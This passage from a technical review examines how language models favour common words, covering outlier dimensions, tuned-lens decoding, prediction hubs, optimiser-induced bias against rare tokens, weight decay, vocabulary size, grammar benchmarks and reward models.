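*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies that found common tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. The OLMo curves match this finding only for tokens that occur more than 10,000 times. How length depends on frequency may differ between input and output vectors and between stages of training, so a result for one matrix does not necessarily hold for the other.

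### StableLM, BERT and the opposite effect

StableLM is a different kind of exception, because its outlier dimensions reduce its preference for common words. Removing all 23 of them lowers accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2%, cuts the number of distinct predictions from 8,029 to 1,821, and raises the slope between prediction counts and word frequency from 1.27 to 1.72.

Researchers had seen the same effect in BERT. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few dimensions, which held less than 0.0001% of the parameters, severely damaged models of the BERT family. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues disabled two such dimensions in BERT base and had it fill in hidden tokens in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. The altered model predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often than the intact model.

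Macocco and colleagues give two possible reasons why most of their models showed the opposite. BERT uses context on both sides of a token, while their models predict the next token from the preceding text. The two teams also defined outliers differently. Puccetti and colleagues looked for unusually large weights in the same position across BERT's layers, and counted a dimension as an outlier only if removing it lowered the score on a language understanding test by at least five times the usual amount.

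Where the dimensions are removed probably matters as well. Puccetti and colleagues disabled them in every layer, which affects all later computation. In an example they show, many of BERT's attention heads normally focus on punctuation and on the markers that separate sentences, but no longer did so without the outliers. A network that has lost part of its ability to use context may fall back on predicting common words. Macocco and colleagues changed only the input to the unembedding matrix, so the change could not disrupt the computation in any layer. This difference would explain the result for BERT but not the one for StableLM.

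The size of BERT's outliers also correlates with frequency, but it is the frequency of the token the model is reading, not the one it predicts. For one of the two dimensions, this correlation is strongest in the middle layers, and for the other it is strong in the early layers and fades towards the output.

To test whether word frequency causes these outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. The model trained on ordinary text developed an outlier dimension whose removal cut accuracy on the language test from 79.6% to 66.9%. The drop was larger for the second model, trained on text with about a tenth as many sentence markers, which fell from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third model, they made token frequencies more even by replacing many occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. Removing this model's worst outlier lowered accuracy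 only from 76.8% to 74.4%.

This is evidence that skewed frequencies contribute to the outliers. But the replacements also turned much of the text into nonsense, and a model that learned less from its training text may lose less performance when the outliers are removed. Frequency is unlikely to be the only cause, because Puccetti and colleagues also found outliers whose removal does damage in an image-classifying transformer, which has no vocabulary.

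## Common words as first guesses inside a single prediction, 2024–2026

During training, a language model first learns to match word frequencies and later to use context. Something similar may happen within a single prediction, as the hidden state passes from layer to layer. When researchers decode the hidden state after the first few layers, they mostly get common words such as "the", which later layers replace. But the decoder would give much the same result if the early layers held almost no information about the next word, so these guesses may come from the decoder rather than the model.

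### Decoding an unfinished hidden state

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state, so the final state equals the state after layer *l* plus all the later updates. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, leaves out those later updates and sends the intermediate state straight to the model's output layer:

logit lens(h_l) = U · norm(h_l)

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer *l*, norm is the final normalisation layer and U is the unembedding matrix. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

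The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) compared the lens's average prediction over many positions with the model's average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

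One cause may be that the later updates don't average out to zero. If the later layers always add roughly the same vector, the output layer depends on it, and leaving it out distorts every decoded prediction. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues therefore adds a learned constant vector b_l for each layer. It also has a learned matrix A_l, which converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer:

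tuned lens(h_l) = U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

Training adjusts only A_l and b_l to minimize the average KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. The tuned lens therefore learns to predict the model's output from the hidden state at layer *l*.

### Mostly common words after the first layer

Gupta and colleagues applied existing tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They gave each model passages from English Wikipedia that broke off at random points. After every layer, they recorded the token with the highest decoded probability and grouped these tokens by frequency rank: 1–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and all others.

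After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, which make up about a quarter of the text. At the last layer, the share was about a third. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up about 10% of the top predictions in early layers and several times as much at the end. The other three models showed a similar trend.

Later layers replaced most of the early top tokens. When the first layer's top token was one of the ten most common, the final prediction was different about 80% of the time. When it ranked below 100 in frequency, the figure was close to 100%. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". In their view, the early layers contain little information about the context, so the best available guess is a word that is common in general.

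In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, the model's final choice first became the top decoded token at around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But a lens that ranked "the" first almost everywhere would produce the same order, because it would match the final choice from the start whenever that choice was "the".

### Guesses that may belong to the decoder

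If the hidden state at some layer contained no usable information about the next token, the tuned lens could only output one fixed distribution, using its constant b_l. The fixed distribution with the smallest average KL divergence from the model's final predictions is the average of those predictions. For a good language model, that average is close to the unigram distribution, so the lens would always rank a very common token first. That token would come from the lens's constant and need not correspond to anything in the layer.

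The four-word language shows what this would look like. Suppose the final layer makes one of two predictions, each in half of all contexts:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final prediction, half of contexts | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Final prediction, other half | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Lens without information, all contexts | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

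The lens ranks word 1 first in every context, but the model ranks it first in only half of them. This would look as if the model had initially predicted the most common word everywhere and later changed half of its predictions.

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens is biased towards common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, each token's average probability under the lens at intermediate layers matched its average at the final layer, and they conclude that the lens does not put extra probability on common tokens. But the uninformed lens in the table also passes this check, since it gives word 1 an average probability of 0.5, the same as the final layer. Training pushes every tuned lens towards this match, however little information the hidden state contains.

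They also argue that a bias in the lens should appear at every layer, because the training method is the same throughout. But a lens that relies on its constant would do so mainly in early layers, where the hidden state is least informative.

The logit lens, which has no trained constant, gives the opposite result, with most of its top tokens in early layers outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the logit lens is known to be unreliable in those layers. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the finding depends on the tuned lens alone.

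In their most direct check, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers. But the other nine of the ten most common tokens kept their full weight, and the lens's output passes through the model's own unembedding matrix, where the rows of common tokens share a frequency direction. A constant that raises the scores of "and", "of" and the comma would therefore probably raise the score of "the" as well.

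Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens by identifying the directions in the model's hidden state that most affected the lens and removing each in turn. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens uses some of the same information as the model. But removing a direction does not change the lens's constant, so the test does not show whether the constant corresponds to anything in the model.

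A trained decoder can produce sensible predictions before the first layer has run. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) used a linear map to turn the input token vectors directly into next-token predictions. In two of three models, the surprisals of these predictions correlated above 0.9 with those of a bigram model. A close match was more likely because the map had learned to imitate a part of the network that predicts bigrams. Still, the result supports their conclusion that the logit lens is too weak to detect many intermediate predictions and the tuned lens may show some that do not exist.

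It also suggests that the first-layer guesses in Gupta and colleagues' study may be closer to bigram than unigram predictions. The hidden state after one layer still contains much information about the current token, and for many tokens, such as "of", the most likely next token is a common word. This would explain why almost a quarter of the first-layer guesses were not among the ten most common tokens.

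The controls therefore do not settle the objection. They support only the weaker conclusion that little information about the final prediction can be easily decoded from the hidden state after the first layer, so the lens's best forecast is usually a common word. A further test would be to give the lens the layer's average hidden state instead of the real one. If its top tokens stayed mostly the same, they would depend little on what the model had computed for each context.

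### Common continuations in the feed-forward layers

Researchers can avoid the decoder problem by changing a model's weights and looking at its normal output. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, used this method to study which layers supply common continuations. They distinguish associations that depend only on the last token, such as "the" after "to", from predictions that combine several earlier tokens. In "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the last token alone makes "the" a likely continuation, but the wider context suggests "Mary".

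They first trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences. Half of the time, a particular trigger token preceded the correct answer, which differed between sequences. The other half, it preceded a generic token, like a simplified "the", that was the same in every sequence. The network learned to predict the generic token within a few steps and the correct answer only later.

In the trained network, the generic token had a probability of about 0.5 after the trigger, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the probability of the correct answer rose to about 0.98. Attention in the second layer focused on places where the answer, not the generic token, had followed the trigger. The feed-forward layer thus supplied the common continuation, while attention supplied the answer from context.

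They also analysed the first gradient step in a simpler network with a vocabulary of *N* ordinary tokens. With equal learning rates, the push towards the generic token was about *N* times stronger in the feed-forward layer than in attention. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly, while attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence. Attention also needs about *N* times as many examples before this signal stands out from random variation. In networks without feed-forward layers, attention learned both kinds of prediction, so the split between the layers is not inevitable.

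In Pythia-1B, Chen and colleagues simplified feed-forward weights with a method called LASER. It replaces a weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only the directions in which the matrix has its largest effects. This changed the model's predictions after "Madrid is located in":

| Next token | Original model | Simplified weights |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
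| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

The change shows that the removed parts of the weights strongly favoured common continuations. It does not show that the model had given "the" too much probability, because "the" is grammatical here and the original model continues with "the north of Spain".

The parts of the model that LASER removes are also useful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LASER raised the accuracy of Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 46.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the standard eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy from 82.7% to 82.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%.

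LASER tends to help most in fairly late layers, and the artificial network stored its generic token in the last feed-forward layer. Late layers therefore seem to add their own bias towards common words, as well as replacing the common words that early layers guess. The context would then have to outweigh this bias, as it does with the outlier dimensions in the last hidden state.

Chang and Bergen found such associations near the network's input. They searched for small sets of weights that could reproduce bigram predictions with all other weights in the layers set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.96 with bigram surprisals. The largest share of these weights was in the first feed-forward layer. Removing them from the full model severely damaged its predictions, and the altered models repeated a single common token. Removing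 an equal number of random weights had almost no effect. The two studies are compatible because a network can store the same association in several places, and Chang and Bergen note that other weights might also reproduce the bigrams.

### Common words among the ten likeliest tokens

Common words remain strong candidates even in a model's final output. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo, OPT, Mistral and Llama-3. They used 50,000 20-word contexts each from novels (Bookcorpus), Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and a sample of the Pile. For each context, they listed the model's ten most probable next tokens. They define a prediction hub as a token that appears in at least 100 of the 50,000 lists.

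Each model had around 500 hubs per collection, led by tokens such as the line break, the comma, "the" and "and". On the Pile sample, Pythia's 540 hubs were about 1% of its vocabulary but filled 65% of the places in the lists. A baseline that used only token frequency would fill every list with the same ten tokens, whereas Pythia's top hub appeared in only 23% of the lists.

Predicting a hub is usually sensible. When Pythia's top prediction on the Pile sample was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. Hub predictions were more accurate in every model and collection.

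Nielsen and colleagues then compared how often each hub appeared in the lists with its frequency in different collections. The table gives the rank correlations for Pythia:

| Contexts from | Frequency in novels | Frequency in Wikipedia | Frequency in Pile sample | Frequency in full training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
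| Pile sample | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For each kind of context, frequency in the same collection is the best predictor. Its advantage over frequency in another genre is large, but its advantage over frequency in the full training text is only 0.01 to 0.06 for Pythia and 0.05 to 0.09 for OLMo. Some of the large gaps come from how the collections were prepared. For example, the novels are entirely in lower case, so "The" has a frequency of zero there even though the models often predict it.

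Nielsen and colleagues describe the hubs as a guessing strategy that adapts to the context. But the hubs can arise without a separate strategy, because even a perfect language model's predictions on novels would average out to the word frequencies of novels. Twenty words are often enough to identify the type of text, and a model that recognises the type will favour its common words.

Pythia's checkpoints show this adaptation developing. The table follows its predictions on the novels:

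| Step | Correlation with frequency in novels | Correlation with frequency in Pile sample | Lists containing the top hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 47% |
| 4,000 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 41% |
| 16,000 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 64,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 39% |
| 143,000 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 34% |

The rising correlations are consistent with the earlier finding that Pythia moves away from the unigram distribution after about step 256, because rank correlations do not measure how much the model relies on frequency. The top hub appears in fewer lists as training goes on, so the model depends less on any single common word. At step 512, the hubs followed word frequencies in the Pile, Pythia's training text, more closely than those in the novels it was given as input. By step 4,000, they followed the novels' frequencies more closely.

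## Whether finished models still favour common words, 2024–2026

Common words would rank high even in perfect predictions, so their high rank in a finished model's predictions doesn't show that the model favours them too much. To show that, researchers have to compare the model's probabilities with the correct ones, and few studies do. In small experiments, some common training settings leave rare tokens with too little probability. Tests on large models have mostly found a different problem, which is that the models have learned less about rare words.

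### Three measures that can disagree

Studies of this question measure three different things:

- the average probability a model gives a token, compared with the token's frequency;
- how often the token is the model's top choice;
- how well the model does where a rare token is the correct one.

Suppose that a language has three words, and that in every context "the" has a probability of 0.6, "a" 0.3 and "lollipop" 0.1. Three models might make these predictions:

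| Model | Probabilities of "the", "a", "lollipop" | "The" as top choice | Accuracy where "lollipop" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| Favours "the" too much | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| Favours "the" too little | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 100% | 0% |

A model is calibrated if the words it gives a 60% probability are correct 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The calibrated model here ranks "the" first every time, although the word makes up only 60% of the text, so it never gets "lollipop" right. The other two models do the same, and the three differ only in the probabilities they assign.

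Always choosing the most probable word would produce only "the" here, but text sampled from a model's full distribution matches the unigram distribution very accurately, according to *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2021). *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Hopton and colleagues' method to estimate a model's own word frequencies from 1,000 short generated sequences.

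But average probabilities can hide errors too. Suppose "the" has a true probability of 0.9 in half of all contexts and 0.3 in the other half, and a model gives it 0.6 everywhere. The average is right, and the model is calibrated because "the" follows in 60% of all contexts. Yet where the true probability is 0.3, the model gives "the" twice the probability it should. Finding this error requires separating the two kinds of context or knowing the true probabilities.

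### What top choices leave open

Much of the evidence on trained models, including that from Gupta and colleagues and from Macocco and colleagues, consists of the models' top choices. These cannot establish that a model gives common words too much probability. Michaelov and colleagues' regression and the study of neuron 417 in Pythia 410M used full probabilities, but neither compared them with the correct probabilities.

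Top choices can also conceal a large error. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) describes a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, from which someone takes one without looking. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when 50.2% would be right. "Red" is the correct top choice, so a count of top choices would find no fault. (This error concerns the numbers in the prompt, not how common the word "red" is.)

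Even a test of probabilities can miss a preference for common words if it checks only the top token. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) adjusts the top token's probability in 45 public models and rescales the other tokens by a common factor. This adjustment would not reveal whether a model gave too much probability to every common word except the one it ranked first.

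A model that gives rare text too little probability does not necessarily give common text too much. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that LSTMs and transformers underestimated the probability of sequences from the language they had learned, especially rare ones, but overestimated the probability of rare, ill-formed sequences.

### How Adam can push rare tokens below their frequency

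An output bias should settle where each token's average predicted probability equals its frequency. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) found that with the Adam optimiser, the bias can settle where the two differ.

A rare token is absent from most training batches, and in each of those batches the gradient lowers its logit slightly. When the token does appear, a much larger gradient raises the logit. Plain gradient descent adds these changes up, and they balance when the predicted probability matches the token's frequency. Adam, however, divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its recent squares. The large gradient enters this average immediately, which reduces its own effect. The average then shrinks over the following steps, which makes the downward steps larger.

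The setting β2 determines how long the running average lasts: about 20 steps at 0.95 and about 1,000 at 0.999. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, Kar calculated where the changes balance if the token appears once every N steps at regular intervals. When N is large, the result is approximately

predicted probability / frequency = κ / [2(e^(κ/2) − 1)], with κ = N(1 − β2)

A token that appears once every 100 steps ends up with about 22% of the probability it should have when β2 = 0.95 (κ = 5), and 97.5% when β2 = 0.999 (κ = 0.1). The learning rate does not appear in the formula, so reducing it slows the drift but does not change its endpoint.

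Sign descent takes steps that are all the same size, so if a token is correct once in 100 times, its logit goes down 99 times for every time it goes up and never settles. The faster progress on rare classes that Kunstner and colleagues found can therefore come with a bias against those classes.

### A small language model with known probabilities

Kar tested the theory on artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it. The text used 2,048 distinct tokens with frequencies close to Zipf's law. Because the true probabilities were known, Kar could compute the KL divergence between them and the model's predictions. The main measure was the natural logarithm of the ratio of a token's average predicted probability to its frequency, so zero means no bias. Rare tokens here are those expected to appear less than once in 20 batches, and common tokens are those expected to appear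 at least once per batch.

| Optimiser | Log-ratio, rare tokens | Probability as a share of frequency | Log-ratio, common tokens | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | −0.22 | 80% | −0.06 | 0.094 |
| Adam, β2 = 0.95 | −2.72 | 7% | 0.04 | 0.228 |
| Adam, β2 = 0.999 | −0.06 | 94% | −0.01 | 0.159 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay), β2 = 0.95 | −2.25 | 11% | 0.06 | 0.183 |
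| AMSGrad, β2 = 0.95 | −0.14 | 87% | 0.01 | 0.124 |
| Coupled Adam, β2 = 0.95 | −0.18 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.124 |

With β2 = 0.95, Adam gave rare tokens about a fifteenth of their proper probability. The formula predicts a smaller bias (a log-ratio of −1.60) because it assumes that tokens appear at regular intervals. When they appear at random, some gaps are very long, and these lower the logit most.

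Raising β2 to 0.999, using AMSGrad and using Coupled Adam each removed nearly all of the bias. AMSGrad divides by the largest value the running average has reached, and Coupled Adam shares one average across the whole vocabulary. Gradient descent has no such bias in theory, so its −0.22 must come from incomplete training. Differences smaller than 0.22 mean little, and this measure cannot be used to rank the three remedies.

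Under Adam, the common tokens received only about 4% too much probability (a log-ratio of 0.04), because rare tokens have little probability to lose. The bias explains only part of the differences in KL divergence. Adam with β2 = 0.999 has almost no bias against rare tokens, but its predictions are still further from the truth than those of AMSGrad.

It is unknown whether large models have this bias, which depends heavily on batch size. By Kar's formula, a token loses a noticeable share of its probability once κ exceeds 1. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that follows Zipf's law exactly, κ exceeds 1 for 86% of the vocabulary when a batch has 4,096 tokens and β2 = 0.95. With the 2.1 million tokens per step used for Pythia, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens that occur less than once in 42 million, and the rarest token in this vocabulary is more than 70 times as common as that. Kar expects the effect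 to matter more in fine-tuning, where batches are small, but fine-tuning runs are also short, so the logits may not have time to drift fully.

Kar also suggests larger batches, or plain gradient descent for the output bias alone, but did not test either in the language model.

### Weight decay and rare tokens

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, and rare tokens get few updates to offset this. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on sets of 25,000 and 75,000 film reviews, using different amounts of weight decay. They compared the usual training loss, in which common tokens count for more, with a loss that counts every distinct token equally.

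| Weight decay | Usual training loss | Loss with equal weight per token | Accuracy with equal weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

The equal-weight loss more than doubled, while the usual loss rose by a third. Accuracy hardly changed, so anyone looking only at top predictions would have missed the effect.

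Pinto and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which the hidden states are free parameters. In this model, the best solution ignores any token whose count is below a threshold, which rises with weight decay. They argue that neglecting rare tokens can be optimal under weight decay, so it need not result from poor training.

However, the experiments provide little evidence about ordinary pretraining. A loss of 0.05 nats means the models had almost memorised the reviews, and the figures were measured on the training text. At a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, the equal-weight loss rose by only 0.004 nats.

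In Kar's experiment, by contrast, weight decay of 0.1 slightly reduced the bias against rare tokens. The two results are compatible because they come from different measurements. Smaller weights make predictions less sharp, which can raise a rare token's probability in the many places where it is the wrong next token and lower it in the few where it is the correct one. Its average probability could then go up even as its loss increases.

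### Larger vocabularies and the loss on common words

Chung and Kim asked why language models improve with larger vocabularies. They trained models with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens on the same text. The smallest vocabulary already had a single token for more than 95% of the 2,500 most common words, so enlarging it mainly added rare tokens and made the token frequencies more uneven.

The table shows the change in loss, in nats per word, from the smallest vocabulary to the largest. The first two loss columns average over words with equal weight, while the overall loss weights words by frequency.

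| Model | Training tokens | 2,500 most common words | 20,000 rarest words | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 10 billion | 4.07 → 3.98 | 11.18 → 13.40 | 3.18 → 3.14 |
| 85 million parameters | 30 billion | 3.85 → 3.74 | 10.20 → 11.79 | 2.99 → 2.94 |
| 450 million parameters | 10 billion | 3.77 → 3.68 | 9.69 → 12.76 | 2.99 → 2.89 |

In the top row, the probability the model gave a rare word where that word was correct fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. The overall loss still improved because common words make up so much of the text. A likely reason for the drop is that a small vocabulary splits a rare word into pieces that also occur in other words, while a large one may give it its own token, which the model sees only a few times.

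Larger models also improved mainly on common words, but they did not get worse on rare ones. Between Pythia's 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions, the loss fell from 3.01 to 2.55 on common words and from 4.99 to 4.93 on rare ones. OLMo-2 showed the same pattern.

A lower loss on "the" means that the model gives it more probability where it is correct. The model may do this by using context better, without giving "the" more probability elsewhere, so these results do not mean that the models came to favour common words too much.

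Chung and Kim argue that developers should exploit uneven word frequencies rather than reduce them. Average accuracy on benchmark tasks rose from 54.5% to 57% with the largest vocabulary, and the same 2,500 words make up 72–78% of the text in those benchmarks. The gains disappeared when they constrained the lengths of the token vectors to remove the frequency information those lengths carry. They treat this as proof that the frequency information caused the gains, but the constraint also limits how sharp the model's predictions can be, which could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to frequency.

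### Grammar tests in which the correct sentence has rarer words

The BLiMP benchmark, which Choshen and colleagues used to study early training, can also test finished models for a preference for common words. One pair contrasts the correct "Grace's piano teachers are known" with the incorrect "Grace's piano teachers are replied". "Known" is over eight times as common as "replied" in the training text, so a preference for common words would favour the correct sentence here, but it would favour the incorrect one in other pairs.

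In *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024) ranked pairs of correct and incorrect sentences by how much more common the differing words were in the correct sentence. They measured frequency bias as a model's accuracy on the top third of pairs minus its accuracy on the bottom third. Three standard types of model, trained on about 10 million words, had a bias of up to 13.7 percentage points.

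Their remedy, syntactic smoothing, changes the training target. Normally the correct token has a target of 1 and every other token has a target of 0. Syntactic smoothing moves a share α of the target to other tokens, mostly those used as the same parts of speech, so rare verbs also get a small update when a common verb is correct. For comparison, they used ordinary label smoothing, which spreads the share evenly over all tokens.

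| Training target | α | Frequency bias, in points | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 9.8 | 71.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.2 | 5.5 | 73.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.5 | 2.7 | 73.0% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.2 | 2.9 | 73.2% |
| Syntactic smoothing | 0.5 | −0.2 | 72.1% |
| Syntactic smoothing, reduced to zero during training | 0.5 at first | 5.7 | 72.3% |

Syntactic smoothing with α = 0.5 removed the bias almost completely, but ordinary label smoothing achieved most of the reduction without any information about grammar. Label smoothing reduces the bias by giving every token a minimum probability, which is about 0.00006 with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and α = 0.5. A token that should have a probability of 0.0001 is normally 100 times as likely as one that should have 0.000001, but after smoothing it is less than twice as likely.

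The drawback of smoothing is that it deliberately teaches the model incorrect probabilities. When Diehl Martinez and colleagues gradually reduced the smoothing to zero, so that the model finished training on the normal target, part of the frequency bias returned.

The measure does not show that a model's probabilities are wrong. Even for a perfect language model, a grammatical sentence with very rare words can be less probable than an ungrammatical one with common words, because people make mistakes and seldom use very rare words. The pairs in the top and bottom thirds may also test different points of grammar, some harder than others.

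### The same grammar with rarer words

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) avoids the second problem by using new sentences for all 67 grammatical challenges, generated at three levels of word frequency. The common words occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words, and the rarest about 16 to 160 times per billion. One pair with very rare words contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with the same sentence using "lolled". Both sentences in a pair use words from the same frequency range, so a general preference for common words should mostly cancel out. The test shows whether a model can still apply the grammar when the words are rare.

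In tests of seven base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families, sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer, as they should. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the common and the rarest words, even though 86% of the related word pairs in the sentences with the rarest words, such as a verb and its object, never occurred in a large corpus of American English, compared with 18% for common words.

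Results differ widely between grammatical challenges, which the average doesn't show. The table gives accuracy with common words and how much it changes with the rarest ones, averaged over six models. The results in the right-hand column come from asking each model whether each sentence was acceptable and comparing the probabilities of "yes".

| Challenge | By sentence probability | By direct question |
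|---|---|---|
| Which verbs can be passive | 79.9%, −14.1 | 91.4%, −15.1 |
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to | 65.3%, −9.9 | 90.5%, −17.9 |
| Which verbs can lack an object | 66.6%, −1.6 | 87.0%, −14.4 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 65.5%, +9.1 | 82.3%, +5.0 |

The largest drops occur where the answer depends on knowing the particular word. To reject "were lolled by the gasman", a model must have learned that "loll" takes no object. Agreement is visible in the word endings, so it requires less knowledge of the word. White and Arase suggest that rare words even help there because common ones can be ambiguous, as in "the man bags", where "bags" could be a noun or a verb.

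People have similar trouble with rare words. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 challenges. On the challenges where the models' accuracy had declined, the speakers' accuracy on the pairs they could decide fell from 97.7% to 87.7% as the words became rarer. They could not decide on a third of the rarest pairs, often because they did not know a word. The models' accuracy on the same pairs fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 when White and Arase kept only pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended answer. Unclear sentences therefore explain only part of the models' decline.

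### After instruction tuning

Most of the studies above tested base models, which have only learned to predict text. Chat models are trained further to follow instructions and give preferred answers, which changes what their probabilities mean. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this training makes a model overconfident, because it concentrates probability on preferred responses without making them correspondingly more accurate.

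White and Arase's results fit this. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B got 58.9% of pairs right when scored by sentence probability, compared with 77.4% for the base model. When asked directly, the tuned model got 88.3% right, the highest score of any model they tested. A chat model's raw probabilities are therefore poor evidence of what it has learned about rare words. They may also be a poor guide to its preference for common words, but nobody has compared that preference before and after tuning with all three measures.

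Reward models, which score possible answers during this further training, may add their own bias towards common words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten of them to score individual tokens as answers to questions about the best, greatest or worst thing. More common words got higher scores in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain some of this. After the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that it comes from the base models, though they did not trace it there.

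### A useful default or a fault

There is a strong case for keeping the preference for common words when predicting ordinary text, because word frequency is part of every correct prediction. Proposals to weaken the preference often change the goal instead of correcting an error. The theoretical paper *Power-Law Decay Loss for Large Language Model Finetuning* (2025) proposes dividing each token's loss by its frequency raised to a power α, so that rare tokens count for more.

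The best prediction under a weighted loss is proportional to the correct probability times the weight. In the four-word language from earlier, the words have frequencies of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If their correct probabilities in a given context are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, even a perfectly trained model with α = 0.5 would predict 0.36, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.14, giving the most common word too little probability.

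That may be worthwhile if rare words matter more for the task than their frequency suggests. Chung and Kim mention that another team found uneven token frequencies harmful in machine translation, the opposite of their own result. They think this is because a few mistranslated rare words can sharply lower a translation's score. In a reward model, favouring common words is not justified as a default, because the scores should reflect how good an answer is, not how often its words occur.

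The bias Kar found is a fault even if the only goal is to predict text accurately, because it moves probabilities away from the true frequencies. Correcting it requires a different optimiser setting but no change to that goal.
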